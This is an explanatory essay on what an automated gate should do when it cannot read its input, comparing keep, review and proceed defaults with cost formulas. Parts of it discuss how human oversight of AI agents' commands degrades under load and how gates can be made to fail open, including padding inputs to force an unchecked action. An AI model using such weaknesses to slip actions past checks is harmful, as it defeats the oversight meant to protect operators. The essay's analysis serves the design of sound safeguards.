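# Keep or Send to Review: What an Automated Gate Should Do When It Cannot Read Its Input

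## What a gate does with an input it cannot read

An automated gate is a check that must give a verdict before a computer system carries out an action. The action can be the deletion of a record, a payment, or a command that an AI agent (a language model that works through software tools) wants to run. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study of gates for such agents, writes one as a function:

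g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

Before the agent's call runs, the function takes the tool's name, the agent's arguments and the current state of the database. It returns either "allow", which lets the call run unchanged, or "reject", which stops the call and gives the agent the reason so that it can plan again.

Sometimes a gate gives no valid verdict on an input, for example because the file is empty or the check runs out of time. The input is then called unreadable, whatever the cause. What the system does with the action in that case is its failure default. Default-to-keep leaves things as they are without asking anyone, which for an agent's command amounts to a denial. Default-to-review holds the action and puts it in a person's queue. Default-to-proceed lets the action go ahead unchecked.

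The choice matters most when an operation is irreversible, meaning that the people responsible cannot restore the earlier state or cannot undo its effects on others. A deleted file can be restored from a backup, but an email cannot be taken back once a stranger has read it. Some systems add an undo window, a fixed period after the action in which someone can still reverse it. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for thirty days, the deletion becomes irreversible only after that period.

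### One record under each default

Suppose a company's cleanup job proposes 10,000 records a day for permanent deletion. A gate checks whether anyone still needs each record. It classifies 9,800 of them but cannot read the other 200, or 2%. One of the 200 is a scanned supplier contract in a file format the gate's software cannot open.

Under default-to-keep, the contract stays where it is and the gate sends no message. If the job proposes the same record tomorrow, the gate will fail on it again. If the contract is still in force, the default has prevented its deletion. If it lapsed years ago, the company keeps storing a useless file, or possibly personal data it had promised to erase.

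Under default-to-review, the contract is also kept overnight, but an employee finds it in her queue the next morning. She opens it in a program that handles the format, sees that it runs until next year, and keeps it. She could also have approved the deletion. How well this works depends on her review load (the number of items she must decide in a given time) and her hit rate (the share of wrong deletions she stops). A reviewer who objected to everything would have a perfect hit rate but would be useless, so the company also has to count false alarms, which are flags on harmless actions. Reviewers' attention also declines. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the common term "approval fatigue" for users clicking "approve" by reflex after too many prompts.

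Under default-to-proceed, the job deletes the contract, as it would after an approval. Nobody learns that there was no verdict unless they happen to read the error log.

### How an input becomes unreadable

Often the problem is in the input. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* lists empty data, partial or truncated data, and late data as problems with the configuration data that large services load. It suggests an alert when a new configuration is smaller than the previous one by a set percentage, which is sensible because a file cut off halfway can still look well formed. The cleanup job's gate will also receive records that are malformed, encrypted, or too long for it to process.

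In other cases the input is fine and the check breaks down. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter in which a language model screens prompts to coding agents, so that confidential data does not leak out. It provides for four failures:

- the model does not respond within the time limit, by default ten seconds;
- the response is not valid JSON (a structured text format), or contains no recognised decision;
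- the network, the login or the service itself fails;
- the model returns a decision value that the filter does not know.

In every one of these cases the filter blocks the prompt.

Whether review helps depends on why the gate couldn't read the input. A person can usually read a record that the gate didn't get to because of a timeout. But a reviewer can't read an encrypted record without the key, so sending it to her takes up her time without bringing the company closer to a decision.

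Some unreadable inputs are never flagged as unreadable. XACML, the standards body OASIS's language for access rules, allows an access-control engine four outcomes: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate and NotApplicable. "Indeterminate" is for a rule that the engine could not evaluate. OASIS's *Mising Attributes*, a 2002 message on the XACML mailing list, assigns this outcome to an expression that requires at least one value and finds none. OASIS's *New Issue#83*, a correction from 2007, narrows this considerably. Unless the rule is marked "MustBePresent", the engine treats a missing value as an empty set and continues, and an empty set need not lead to "Indeterminate".

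Suppose the cleanup job's gate checks whether a record's list of legal holds (orders to preserve it) has any entries, but the list has failed to load. The gate finds an empty list, treats the record as having no hold, and approves the deletion. The failure default doesn't apply, because the gate did return a verdict. Any policy for unreadable inputs therefore requires a gate that can distinguish an empty input from one it could not read.

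### "Could not read" and "read it and was unsure"

A gate may also read a record perfectly well and be unable to decide. Researchers in machine learning studied this case as early as 1970, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, note. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) sets out a common construction. Let πᵢ(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to answer i for item x. Its confidence is the largest of these:

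r(x) = maxᵢ πᵢ(x)

The designer picks a threshold t, and the classifier abstains whenever r(x) falls below t. Suppose t is 0.9 and the gate gives a contract 0.55 for "still needed" and 0.45 for "no longer needed". Then r(x) is 0.55, so the gate abstains. Raising t makes the gate abstain more often but leaves fewer errors among the answers it does give.

The classifier can abstain because the item is ambiguous, falling in a region where the right answer is unclear, or because it is novel, with little or nothing like it in the training data. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, compares abstention to a person's suspended judgement. Both are neutral responses to a question under consideration, and neither is one of the ordinary answers. But an abstention still carries information about the item. A note that the contract resembles both live and dead contracts gives the reviewer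 a starting point, and Schuster quotes the suggestion that abstentions can show a human decision-maker which cases need further or more precise information.

An unreadable contract has no πᵢ at all, so r(x) is undefined and there is nothing to compare with the threshold. If failures strike records regardless of their content, then

P(still needed | unreadable) = P(still needed)

and the company knows exactly as much about the contract as it did before the gate ran. In practice failures may well cluster, for instance among old scans. The company would have to establish that separately, by examining a sample of unreadable records.

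Designs differ in how clearly they separate the two cases. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, adds a "defer" verdict for actions whose risk the system cannot settle at the time. In its example, an agent starts replacing passwords and keys outside the usual maintenance window, so the system can read the action but is unsure about it. But AARM also lists an incomplete history of earlier actions as grounds for deferral, which is closer to missing input. *PolicyGuard* separates the cases more clearly, because its model can return "review" as a verdict but a failure of the model always produces a block.

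### Fail-open and fail-closed

Engineers call a check fail-open if its failure lets the action through, and fail-closed if its failure stops the action. For the cleanup job, default-to-proceed is fail-open. Keep and review are both fail-closed, since the contract still exists the next morning under either one. They differ only later, when a reviewer may approve a deletion that default-to-keep would continue to block. The common advice to "fail closed" therefore rules out default-to-proceed but doesn't help choose between keep and review.

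MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, classes failing open as a design flaw. It traces the flaw to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down, and warns that the flaw gives administrators a false sense of security. One of its examples is a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the connection it is meant for. When its address table overflows, the switch may broadcast traffic to every connection, including an eavesdropper's. An attacker can cause this by flooding the table with forged addresses. An employee could exploit a deletion gate that fails open in a similar way, by padding a record they wanted gone until it was too long for the gate to check.

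*Reason Less, Verify More* favors failing open. If a gate's own code crashes, the surrounding software records the error and lets the agent's call run, so that bugs in the gate do not block legitimate work. *PolicyGuard* reaches the opposite conclusion because a missed leak exposes data irreversibly, while a needless block only inconveniences a developer. The disagreement is about which mistake does more harm, and that depends on the operation. A permanent deletion looks much more like the leak because it is also irreversible.

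### The principle of fail-safe defaults

The classic statement of the fail-closed position is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its eight design principles, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so nobody has access until a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965.

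Saltzer and Schroeder base their argument on the effects of design mistakes. The designers of a large system will not have thought properly about every object. An object they overlook stays closed if access requires explicit permission, but open if access is allowed unless a rule forbids it. They add that users will soon notice a mechanism that wrongly refuses access, but may not notice one that wrongly allows it, because they don't usually try to open things that should be closed to them.

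Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and people inside may use only in an emergency. If that door had an electric lock and the power failed, staying locked would protect the stock, while unlocking would let people escape a fire. A well-designed exit does both by staying locked from the street while the inside handle always works, but the designer first has to decide whom the door should protect and from what.

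### What "keep" protects depends on the operation

The same decision arises for default-to-keep. It preserves the current state, and the current state may be the harmful one.

| Action that the gate checks | What default-to-keep leaves in place | Mistake it prevents | Harm it can let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a company record | The record in storage | Loss of a record that someone needs | Retention of data that should have gone |
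| Taking down a reported post | The post online | Removal of a legitimate post | Readers go on seeing a harmful post |
| Dropping a document from an AI training set | The document in the set | Loss of useful text | A model trains on dangerous material |
| Running an agent's command | The system as it was | Damage from a bad command | An urgent repair does not happen |

The terms "open" and "closed" become ambiguous for the post and the training document. The failed check stopped the takedown, so it failed closed with respect to that action, but it failed open for the readers the filter is meant to protect. A designer can reverse this by changing the action that the gate controls. If a document enters the training set only after passing the gate, an unreadable document stays out, and doing nothing becomes the cautious choice. This matters because training is hard to reverse. Removing a document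 from the set afterwards does not remove its influence from a model that has already trained on it.

Failing closed has a drawback even where it is clearly right. NIST's *fail secure*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the term as a way of stopping that preserves the secure state, but adds that the failure may still damage some resource.

### Silence or a queue

For the deletion of records, then, default-to-keep errs in the right direction. But Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about detection does not apply here, because it relies on users complaining when the system wrongly locks them out of a file, and nobody complains about a record that is wrongly kept.

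Imagine that the gate's classifier goes down and all 10,000 records become unreadable. Under default-to-keep, the job deletes nothing and the day looks normal from outside. The fault could last for months, until someone wonders why storage keeps filling up. Under default-to-review, 10,000 items land in a queue that normally receives 200, and the staff know by mid-morning that something has broken. The drawback is that they must make 200 decisions on every ordinary day, many of them about records that no one would have missed. The 1975 paper's glossary has a term, "prescript", for a rule that makes room for human judgement before access, but such a rule works only as well as reviewers can still judge after handling their other decisions.

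Google's guidance for bad configuration data combines elements of both approaches. The service keeps running in its previous state, raises an alert about the bad input, and waits for a person's approval before using the new data. In the cleanup job, one alert could report the broken classifier and spare the staff 10,000 separate requests. But alerts also take up attention, and according to the same guidance, people eventually ignore the ones sent by email. The guidance is to send anything worth a person's time as either a call for immediate action or a ticket for the coming days.

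Before an irreversible operation, a gate can either keep a record it cannot read or send it to review. Keeping the record requires no human work but can hide a broken gate. Sending it to review exposes the fault, but takes up attention that reviewers may need for the records that matter.

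## Calculating which default costs least

Whether a review is worth the attention it takes depends on what each mistake costs and how often the reviewer makes one. For the cleanup job, six quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- q is the chance that the proposed deletion is wrong.
- L is the loss if a wrong deletion goes ahead.
- D is the cost of not carrying out a deletion that was right.
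- c is the cost of one review.
- h is the reviewer's hit rate.
- f is the share of right deletions that the reviewer stops by mistake.

### The cost per unreadable record

Default-to-proceed costs the company L whenever the deletion was wrong, which comes to qL on average. Default-to-keep costs nothing when the deletion was wrong, because it never happens, but it costs D when the deletion was right. A review costs c every time. After that, a wrong deletion gets past the reviewer with probability q(1 − h), and she blocks a right one with probability (1 − q)f. Per record, then:

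Proceed: qL

Keep: (1 − q)D

Review: c + q(1 − h)L + (1 − q)fD

Suppose that 5% of the deletions proposed for unreadable records are wrong. Losing a needed record costs $10,000 on average, and storing a useless one costs $20. A review takes two minutes of an employee's time, which costs $2, and the employee wrongly stops 5% of the correct deletions. Deleting the records without review then costs 0.05 × 10,000 = $500 per record, and keeping them costs 0.95 × 20 = $19. If the employee catches 90% of the wrong deletions (a hit rate of 0.9), review costs 2 + 50 + 0.95 = $52.95 per record. With a hit rate of 0.99, it costs 2 + 5 + 0.95 = $7.95.

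If a reviewer stops nine out of ten wrong deletions, her decisions would still cost the company almost three times as much as leaving the records alone. The two options cost the same at a hit rate of about 0.968. The threshold is this high because L is 500 times D, so one wrong deletion that she lets through cancels the benefit of 500 right ones.

### What review adds to keeping

Review is cheaper than keeping when

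c + q(1 − h)L < (1 − q)(1 − f)D

The left side is the staff time that review takes plus the harm from wrong deletions the reviewer approves. The right side is the value of the correct deletions she approves. Stopping a wrong deletion doesn't count as a benefit of review, because default-to-keep already stops all of them. Compared with keeping, review can only add to these irreversible mistakes.

Compared with default-to-proceed, review looks like the careful option, and almost any reviewer is worth having. At the figures above, a reviewer who stopped only one wrong deletion in a hundred would save $5 in expected losses per record, at a cost of $2.95.

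The right side of the inequality is $18.05 here, so even a reviewer who never missed a wrong deletion would be too expensive if she needed more than 18 minutes per record. If she can't open the record either, the company pays $2 for her time and keeps the record anyway, for a total of $21.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes that possibility in a similar calculation. A robot that has failed at a task can carry out the repair its own diagnosis suggests, or ask a person first. The expected cost of asking accounts for the chance that the answer is wrong, or that it is unhelpful and leaves the robot with its own diagnosis. In the worked example, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time has an expected cost of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80% the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Raising the cost of the question itself from 1 to 6 lowers the accuracy below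 which the robot should ask from 82% to 24%, and at 10 it should never ask.

### From the reject option to three choices

The idea of putting a price on not answering comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with the cost-based version, in which the classifier abstains if the expected cost of a mistake is higher than a set price for abstaining. If abstaining costs $2 and a wrong deletion costs $10,000, the classifier abstains whenever the chance of a wrong deletion is above 0.02%.

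A fixed price does not reflect what happens to the item afterwards. Lawyers face this problem when they must hand documents to an opponent but may withhold privileged ones, such as letters between lawyer and client. In *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani start from a rule much like Chow's, in which a person reads a document if the expected cost of the software's mistake exceeds the cost of reading it, about $5. For a privileged document disclosed by mistake, they suggest an expected cost of $2,000, based on a 2% chance of a $100,000 settlement. The firm ranks its documents by expected cost and reads down the list until that cost no longer exceeds $5.

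This first version assumes that the human reader makes no errors. Oard and colleagues then drop that assumption and give people and software separate error rates and running costs. Their formula for manual review has the same three parts as the one above, with wrongful disclosure replacing L and needless withholding replacing D. They compare manual with automatic review, since a firm can't simply withhold everything.

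A third choice appears in three-way decision theory, where the options are to accept, reject or defer. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, sets out the thresholds that the theorist Yao derived from the costs of each outcome. With the cleanup job's costs put in, they become:

Proceed if q < (c + fD) / (hL + fD)

Keep if q > ((1 − f)D − c) / ((1 − h)L + (1 − f)D)

Review anything in between.

At a hit rate of 0.9, review costs least only when q is between about 0.03% and 1.7%. At 0.99, the upper limit rises to about 14%. A q of 5% is only within the second range, so the better reviewer changed the answer.

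Derner applies the theory to robots that must execute, question or refuse an instruction. The loss is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2, because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. The term (1 − h) represents the same risk in the review formula. In tests on written household instructions, the gate's average loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for an unguarded agent and two kinds of prompt. Across all the test sets, the gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions.

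The same experiments show how much the gate depends on a graded probability. When Derner let the gate rely only on a vote among ten sampled answers, the vote was often unanimous and gave the gate very little information. In two of six model configurations, the gate never executed a clear instruction. An unreadable record has no probability of its own, so the company can only use the q of the record's group, and the formulas give the same result for every record in that group.

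It therefore helps to group records by the cause of the failure. Suppose that timeouts happen at random and that 1 in 500 proposed deletions is wrong. Then q is 0.2% for a record whose check timed out. Keeping that record costs $19.96, while reviewing it costs about $5, even with the weaker reviewer. The gate should still keep old scans with a q of 5%, so a single failure default would be wrong for one of the two groups.

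After a timeout, the system can also run the check again, which is cheaper than review. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), on agents that rely on stored information, gives the general rule that an agent should make a further query if the query's price plus the expected cost of the decision afterwards is lower than the cost of deciding now. A second attempt at reading a record costs a fraction of a cent, so it is worth making even if the chance of success is small. Retrying a corrupted file has no chance of success, and the system would repeat the same failure until someone limited the attempts.

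### When doing nothing is expensive

Leaving a record in storage costs only $20. Other operations have a much larger D, which changes the cheapest default. In the table, the other figures are unchanged and the reviewer is the one with a hit rate of 0.9.

| Cost of not taking a right action (D) | Proceed | Keep | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $500 | $19 | $52.95 | Keep |
| $1,000 | $500 | $950 | $99.50 | Review |
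| $20,000 | $500 | $19,000 | $1,002 | Proceed |

Keeping is cheapest until D reaches about $58, and review is cheapest from there to about $9,400. Beyond that, the reviewer's false alarms become the main expense, because stopping 5% of actions this urgent costs more than she saves by catching wrong ones. The formula also understates the cost of review at this end of the scale, because it leaves out the harm done while the request waits.

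*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a gate for robots that take instructions from a language model, uses different defaults for ordinary and emergency actions. It rejects any ordinary action if the mission has expired, a field is missing or the policy checker has crashed. But it still allows a small set of emergency actions approved in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or calling for help. Someone has already weighed the consequences of these actions, so the robot doesn't need a verdict during an accident. The paper warns specifically against a controller that executes the model's raw command because the gate has crashed.

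In medical triage, waiting can be as bad as a wrong decision. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes software that sorts patients by urgency from descriptions in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. If the model is missing, cannot classify a case or runs out of time, the system records no urgency level and staff get an error telling them to triage the patient by hand. An earlier build fell back on keyword matching, which sent most critical cases in a test set to the routine queue with a confident message. The developers withhold the exact rates because they lost the script that produced them. They removed the fallback because "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged". Keeping and proceeding are both poor defaults here because the patient needs a decision, and the hospital already has staff whose job is to make that decision.

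Some designers expect blocking to do more harm than letting input through, the reverse of the judgment behind *PolicyGuard*, which blocks a coding agent's prompt whenever its own check fails. *BACGUARD* (2026) stops users of a web application from reaching other people's data, but by default it lets a request through if it cannot match the address to one it knows. Its designers expect most such addresses to be harmless, meaning a low q, and want to avoid breaking them. Operators can instead block these requests and accept some false alarms until the guard has a full list of addresses. The low q is an assumption about the application, and it is weakest for addresses that nobody has catalogued.

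### What extra items do to the reviewer

The formulas so far assume that the reviewer's hit rate stays the same however many records she sees in a day. Suppose the gate also sends her 40 readable records a day because it is unsure about them, and deleting 8 of them would be wrong. At a hit rate of 0.9, she misses an average of 0.8 wrong deletions a day.

Now the company adds the 200 unreadable records, 10 of which would be wrong to delete. The reviewer has 240 decisions to make a day instead of 40. Suppose her hit rate falls to 0.6, though experiments would be needed to find the real drop. She now lets through 40% of 18 wrong deletions, or 7.2 a day. Of these, 4 are unreadable records that would have been safe under default-to-keep. The other 3.2 come from the original 40 decisions, where she used to miss 0.8.

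In money, the additional wrong deletions cost $64,000 a day. Staff time adds $400, and the right deletions she stops among the new records add $190. Keeping all 200 would have cost $3,800. To allow for this effect, let N be the number of unreadable records, m the number of wrong deletions already in her queue, and h₀ and h₁ her hit rates before and after. Adding the records pays only if

Nc + Nq(1 − h₁)L + m(h₀ − h₁)L < N(1 − q)(1 − f)D

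The third term is the damage to decisions unrelated to the unreadable records, and it grows quickly. Sending the new records to her would gain the company $3,210 a day if she caught every wrong deletion among them, but a fall in her hit rate on the old records from 0.90 to 0.86 would cancel almost all of that gain.

Research on deferring to people has gradually moved towards this problem. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 2018 objection by Madras and colleagues that methods descended from Chow's ignore how good the human is. Later methods estimate this and send each case to whoever is more likely to be right, but if one expert is better than everyone else, they send her every case. Alves and colleagues therefore limit each person's workload and look for the assignment with the lowest total cost.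 In simulated fraud detection with nine artificial analysts, this cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The simulation still assumes that analysts perform equally well on their first case and their last.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) make a person's accuracy depend on how many cases they have already handled. In one example curve, accuracy starts at 0.9, rises towards 1.0 as the person warms up, and then falls towards 0.7. They took the curve's shape from psychological research and simulated the experts. As one reason not to assume that experts never tire, they cite a report of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, against a typical 50.

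The model closest to an agent's approval queue is in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026). Turan scored 125 agent actions for risk and simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable up to a certain number of requests. Each request beyond that lowers her reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 10 requests, the safest policy sent her 64% of the actions, and 56% of the dangerous ones got through. When she was sent everything, 69% did. With a capacity of 50, 22% of the dangerous actions got through under the safest policy and 39% when she was sent everything.

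Turan points out that this result follows from the assumed curve and that only a study of real people could confirm it. The model also has no option to keep things as they are by default, so any action that doesn't go to the reviewer runs unchecked. Easing her workload therefore means letting some dangerous actions through. A gate that can leave things as they are doesn't face that trade-off, so the case for sending the reviewer fewer items is stronger than in Turan's simulation.

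Sending extra items to review also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only occasionally and answers at most one question at a time. It proves that no ranking of the questions based on each task alone can be optimal, because the right order depends on everything else that is waiting. The paper's method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, the combined loss from waiting, searching and using the person's time was 18% to 31% lower on average with this method than with three common rules for when to ask. This loss excludes wrong answers because the person in the model always answers correctly. An agent that finds the answer by itself withdraws its question. This feature would suit a review queue well, since a gate that recovers from a fault could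 take its records back.

A falling hit rate is hard to notice from the outside because reviewers still clear the queue every day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and warns that it can exist long before any particular failure gets through. The company might take 240 completed reviews as proof that the process worked.

### Why more reports can carry less information

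A queue can become less useful even if the reviewer never tires. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) shows this with a model of money laundering. Banks in the United States must report suspicious transactions to the government. They risk a fine if they fail to report one that turns out to be criminal, but they face no fine for reporting an innocent one. A bank facing large fines will therefore report transactions it hardly suspects, and in the extreme case all of them.

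In the model, the bank sees either a high or a low warning signal for each transaction, but its report cannot convey how suspicious it is. Let α be the share of transactions that are criminal and δ the chance that the signal is right. If the bank reports only high signals, the probability that a reported transaction is criminal is

αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

With α at 5% and δ at 90%, this probability is about 32%, so a report gives investigators a good deal of information. If the bank reports everything, the probability falls back to 5%. The reports then give investigators no information, but the bank has still paid to produce them.

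The designer of a deletion gate has similar incentives. She may lose her job over a wrong deletion, but nobody will blame her for sending one more record to review. In the example, adding the unreadable records to the queue lowers the share of wrong deletions from 20% to 7.5%. In Takáts's model, the damage comes from reports that all look the same, so part of the problem is easy to fix. Marking each record "gate unsure" or "gate could not read" would let the reviewer start with the records that are more likely to be wrong, but it wouldn't give her more time.

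Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, because every report makes the others less useful and the bank doesn't bear that harm. A company could similarly charge each review to the budget of the team whose job produced it. The charge would have to include the harm to the rest of the queue, which in the example was far greater than the $2 of staff time.

The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts reports that fines imposed by the US agency that collects the reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and that the number of reports climbed steeply while prosecutions declined after 1999. This fits the model, but these are national totals from a period that includes the attacks of September 2001, so other explanations fit too. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used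 data on individual Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones. So more pressure to report doesn't necessarily produce noise, at least when an inspector looks at how the bank makes its decisions. There is less reason for optimism about unreadable records, because more pressure can't give the gate a signal to pass on.

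### When everything fails at once

An average of 200 unreadable records a day doesn't show how much the number varies from day to day. If each record failed independently with a probability of 2%, the daily number would nearly always be between 170 and 230, but failures often share a cause. For example, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), on Anthropic's coding agent, says that one malformed file of centrally managed settings stops every session on the machine. A reviewer may have time for 200 records on most days but be unable to keep up during an outage.

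Suppose the gate breaks and all 10,000 records go to review. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour days for one person, and the next 10,000 records arrive the following morning. Nobody will read them properly. Probably either the backlog will never clear or someone will approve the whole batch.

Suppose the only wrong deletions in such a day's batch are the 18 from the earlier example. Proceeding would cost 18 × $10,000 = $180,000, while keeping would cost 9,982 × $20 = $199,640. The cost formulas therefore give the strange result that the company should let a broken gate approve everything.

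The mistake is in D. The $20 was the cost of never deleting a useless record, but here the company only has to keep the records until somebody repairs the gate. If $20 pays for a year of needless storage, one more day costs about five cents, and keeping the whole batch for a day costs around $550. Review would cost $38,000 in staff time and wrong deletions alone, even if staff could find the 333 hours and the hit rate stayed at 0.9.

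### Waiting pays only if someone learns something

Economists worked out the value of such a delay for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a choice between preserving a natural area and developing it, where development is permanent and its future benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A planner can decide today on the basis of average benefits, or leave the land alone and decide in the second period, when the benefits are known. The difference between the two is called the quasi-option value:

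E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete])

Here "keep" and "delete" stand for the benefit of each choice, and E is the average over what might turn out to be true. The first term is the average benefit to a planner who waits and can pick the better choice in every case, and the second is the average benefit to one who must pick whichever choice is better on average. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk.

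For an unreadable record with a q of 5%, deleting loses $500 on average and keeping loses $19. A company that must make a final decision today should therefore keep the record. If it can wait until tomorrow to find out whether anyone needs the record, it will choose correctly and lose only the day's delay. The quasi-option value is therefore $19, which is also the most the company should pay to find out.

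Waiting is useful only if it brings new information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whatever the planner does. Silent default-to-keep doesn't meet this condition. If the software can't open a scanned contract today, the company will know no more about it in a year unless somebody adds support for the file format, finds the missing key or restarts the classifier.

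### One report per cause

This suggests a fourth option besides proceed, keep and review. The system keeps every unreadable record and sends one fault report for each cause, stating the type of failure and how many records it affected. A person then repairs the gate, and the gate decides what happens to the records.

Let F be the cost of handling one fault report, including the repair, and n the number of records that share the cause. Let r be the chance that the repair works, and k the cost of delaying a right deletion until then. Per record, the option costs

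F/n + r(1 − q)k + (1 − r)(1 − q)D

Suppose handling a report costs $1,000 and the repair takes a week and works half the time. For one day's 200 scans, the cost is 5 + 0.18 + 9.50 = $14.68 per record. The repaired gate will also make mistakes. If it misses one wrong deletion in a hundred, that adds $2.50, bringing the total to about $17. This is less than the $19 for silent keeping but more than the $7.95 for the excellent reviewer. The reviewer's figure holds only if she can take on 200 more records a day and still miss only one wrong deletion in a hundred.

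The advantage grows with the number of records that share a cause. If the same kind of scan turns up every day for a month, the $1,000 is spread over 6,000 records. In an outage that affects all 10,000, it comes to ten cents each. A cause that affects only a handful of records isn't worth an engineer's time. Those records can stay where they are, or go to a reviewer if keeping them costs enough.

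One report per cause also avoids the dilution in Takáts's model, because requests about a broken classifier no longer bury other requests. For the grouping to work, the gate has to record why it failed. *PolicyGuard*'s four kinds of failure, from timeouts to unknown decision values, would be reasonable categories to start with.

The gate's statistics need the same care. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proposes marking an action as "unevaluated" when the check reached no verdict, and leaving such actions out of any compliance rate. Otherwise, an outage would look like a day of perfect compliance if the company counted them as approved, or a day of widespread violations if it counted them as violations.

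### When the figures are wrong

Companies rarely know L or q. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when its input probabilities contain errors, and the cost formulas have the same weakness. Oard and colleagues recommend rerunning the calculation with different assumptions to see whether the decision changes. For the reviewer with a hit rate of 0.9, keeping is cheaper than review as long as L is above $3,210, so a company that estimates its loss at between $5,000 and $50,000 doesn't need a better estimate to choose between them.

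To estimate q, the company can examine a random sample of unreadable records by hand. As a rule of thumb, if n sampled records contain no wrong deletion, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The company would need about 180 records with no wrong deletion to show that q is low enough for review to beat keeping at a hit rate of 0.9. It would need about 1,500 to show that proceeding beats keeping, because q must be below 0.2%. The hit rate is no easier to establish, since a reviewer would have to stop more than 90 wrong deletions in a row before the company could be 95% confident that her hit rate was above 0.968.

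The usual way to allow for remaining unknowns is to add a safety margin. Oard and colleagues recall that James Webb, the head of NASA, told President Kennedy that the Apollo programme would cost $20 billion after his engineers had estimated $8 billion to $12 billion. They similarly suggest reading a little further down the list than the formula requires. That advice suits lawyers, whose alternative to reading a document is to trust the software. For a deletion gate, adding a margin means assuming a larger L, which favours keeping the record over sending it to review.

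Averages can also hide a rare catastrophe. If q is 0.01% and the expected loss is $1, proceeding looks cheap even if the one record in 10,000 is irreplaceable. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* therefore adds a second condition. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is no greater than the cost of abstaining and the probability of serious harm is below a fixed limit.

All the formulas treat failures as accidents, but anyone who can make an input unreadable or fill the review queue can choose the outcome that suits them.

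The cost of keeping is the assumption most likely to change over time. Two hundred records a day add up to 73,000 a year, and a data breach would expose all of them at once. If storing a record costs $20 a year, keeping it for nearly three years costs $58, the point at which review becomes cheaper even with the weaker reviewer. Costs can also jump when errors pass a threshold. In one example from Oard and colleagues, a law firm can withhold a few documents too many without penalty, but past a margin of 4% the other side may challenge the whole review, and the firm may have to hand over everything it claimed as privileged.

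Keeping a record can also do permanent harm. The OECD notes in its account of quasi-option value that both the benefits lost and the costs incurred may be permanent. A company that keeps a former customer's medical file past the promised deletion date can still delete it, but that won't recover a copy someone has already stolen. Keeping by default is therefore safest when someone must decide by a set date what to do about each kept record, or about the fault that made it unreadable.

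## Experiments on how well people review what they are sent

In the cleanup example, sending an item to review was better than keeping it only if the reviewer stopped about 97% of the wrong deletions. The closest measurements are of people who approve an AI agent's commands, read X-rays or answer automated alarms, and most of the measured rates are much lower.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

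The largest of these experiments appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August announcement that a classifier would take over most permission decisions in the company's coding agent. Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment, where the agent asked for their permission as they worked. Once in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

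The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers caught only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

So both checks caught 137 commands and both missed 110. If these testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed, they would have caught 6 of the 116 dangerous ones, or about 5%. The dangerous commands that the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to send a gate's difficult cases to a person, but it matters less for timeouts, which may have nothing to do with how hard a command is to judge.

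At a hit rate of 13.6%, reviewing an unreadable record in the cleanup job would cost about $435, compared with $500 for deleting it unchecked and $19 for keeping it.

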